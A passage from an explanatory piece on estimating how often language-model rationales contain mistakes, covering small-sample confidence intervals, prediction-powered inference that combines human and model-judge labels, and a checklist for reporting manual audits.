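| Multistep arithmetic | 238 | 0 |

The same model can therefore have very different flaw rates on different tasks. For logical deduction, 45 correct answers are enough to show that most had a mistake in the rationale, because 39 of them did, which gives an exact confidence interval of 73% to 95%. A small audit can settle a question when the rate is far from the threshold that matters, which here is 50%.

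In the arithmetic row, at least 17 chains had wrong answers but no marked mistake. Correct arithmetic from the right starting numbers cannot end in a wrong answer, so either the annotators missed something or the program rejected a right answer because of its format. Wrong answers can therefore be used to test how well the annotators catch mistakes without extra annotation, although flaws behind right answers are probably harder to find.

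These totals don't measure how often PaLM 2 makes mistakes, because Tyen and colleagues fixed the share of wrong answers at 85%. They make a similar point about their method for repairing a chain by rewriting it from its first mistake. On the shuffled objects task, the method corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. At those rates, it would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for one that started at 99%. Whether the method helps therefore depends on how often the model was right to begin with, which cannot be estimated from the sample.

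### Adding a model judge's labels

A model judge can read thousands of rationales cheaply, but its errors may bias the result. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automatic ones, without assuming anything about how good the automatic labels are.

Suppose a judge flags 14% of 5,000 rationales. On another 100, chosen at random, the judge flags 15 and people flag 10. The judge's rate is 5 percentage points too high on these 100, so the corrected estimate for all the rationales is 14% − 5% = 9%.

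*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate, which can be written as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [e − (θ − p)²]/m

where n is the number of rationales with only a judge's label, m is the number with both labels, p is the judge's flaw rate, θ is the true rate, and e is how often the judge and the people disagree. A large n makes the first term negligible, but only more human labels or a better judge can reduce the second. The table shows the standard error for a true rate of 10%, with 100 human labels and 5,000 judge labels.

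| Judge | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None, human labels only | 3.0 points |
| Catches 90% of flaws, 1% false alarms | 1.4 points |
| Catches 60% of flaws, 5% false alarms | 2.9 points |
| Catches 61% of flaws, 17% false alarms | 4.3 points |

An excellent judge improves the estimate more than 300 extra human labels would, but the judge in the third row barely improves it. With the error rates of the judges in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (last row), the combined estimate is worse than an estimate from the human labels alone.

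*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this last problem by weighting the judge's labels by how accurate they are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. A weight of zero leaves just the human labels, so a well-chosen weight should not make the estimate worse. With the best weight, the judge in the last row would make 100 human labels about as informative as 111.

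*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) recommends combining human labels with the judge's labels when people can label only a few hundred examples or fewer. But rare flaws remain a problem. If people label 50 rationales and find two with flaws, the estimate of how many flaws the judge misses depends on those two. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tests the method for ranking models with 5% of items labelled. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time on two benchmarks and 95% on a third, though these figures are uncertain.

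The choice of which rationales people label also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method assume researchers choose items without regard to earlier results. If people read only what the judge flagged, they learn about its false alarms but not the flaws it misses. Newer versions allow selective labelling if the calculation accounts for the selection.

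### Proving that a failure exists

A single confirmed case refutes a claim that something never happens, with no need to estimate how often it does. The penguin rationale proves that a model can get a right answer without completing the reasoning, and no larger sample could overturn that. An accuracy score could not have revealed this case, because the answer was right.

An audit can also suggest what to fix. Wei and colleagues read the rationales for 50 wrong answers and found that 8% were wrong only because of faulty calculation, so they added a program that recalculated every equation. If 8% were the true share of all wrong answers, accuracy would rise by 0.08 × 85.7 ≈ 7 percentage points. On the whole dataset, it rose by 3.5 points, from 14.3% to 17.8% in their main table of results (the appendix's text gives 17.3%). This is half the estimate but within its margin of error, since an interval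 of 3% to 19% for that share implies a gain of about 3 to 16 points.

An auditor who notices a new kind of flaw can define it and have other people or a model judge look for it in a larger sample.

### What a report of an audit should state

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that asks researchers to explain what variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. It also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. A report of a manual audit should include this and somewhat more:

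- the model, prompt and dataset, and whether the model wrote its rationale before or after the answer
- how many rationales were available, how the researchers chose the sample, and whether they selected on right or wrong answers
- the model's accuracy, so that readers can reweight the results
- the definition of a flaw, with borderline cases such as 60 − 1/3 = 40, and whether the categories came before or after the reading
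- who read the rationales, whether they had a stake in the result, whether they saw the correct answer, and how often independent readers agreed
- the count in every category, with intervals that suit small samples
- an estimate of how many flaws the readers missed, from planted flaws or a second reading
- the rationales themselves with their labels, so that others can apply a stricter or looser definition
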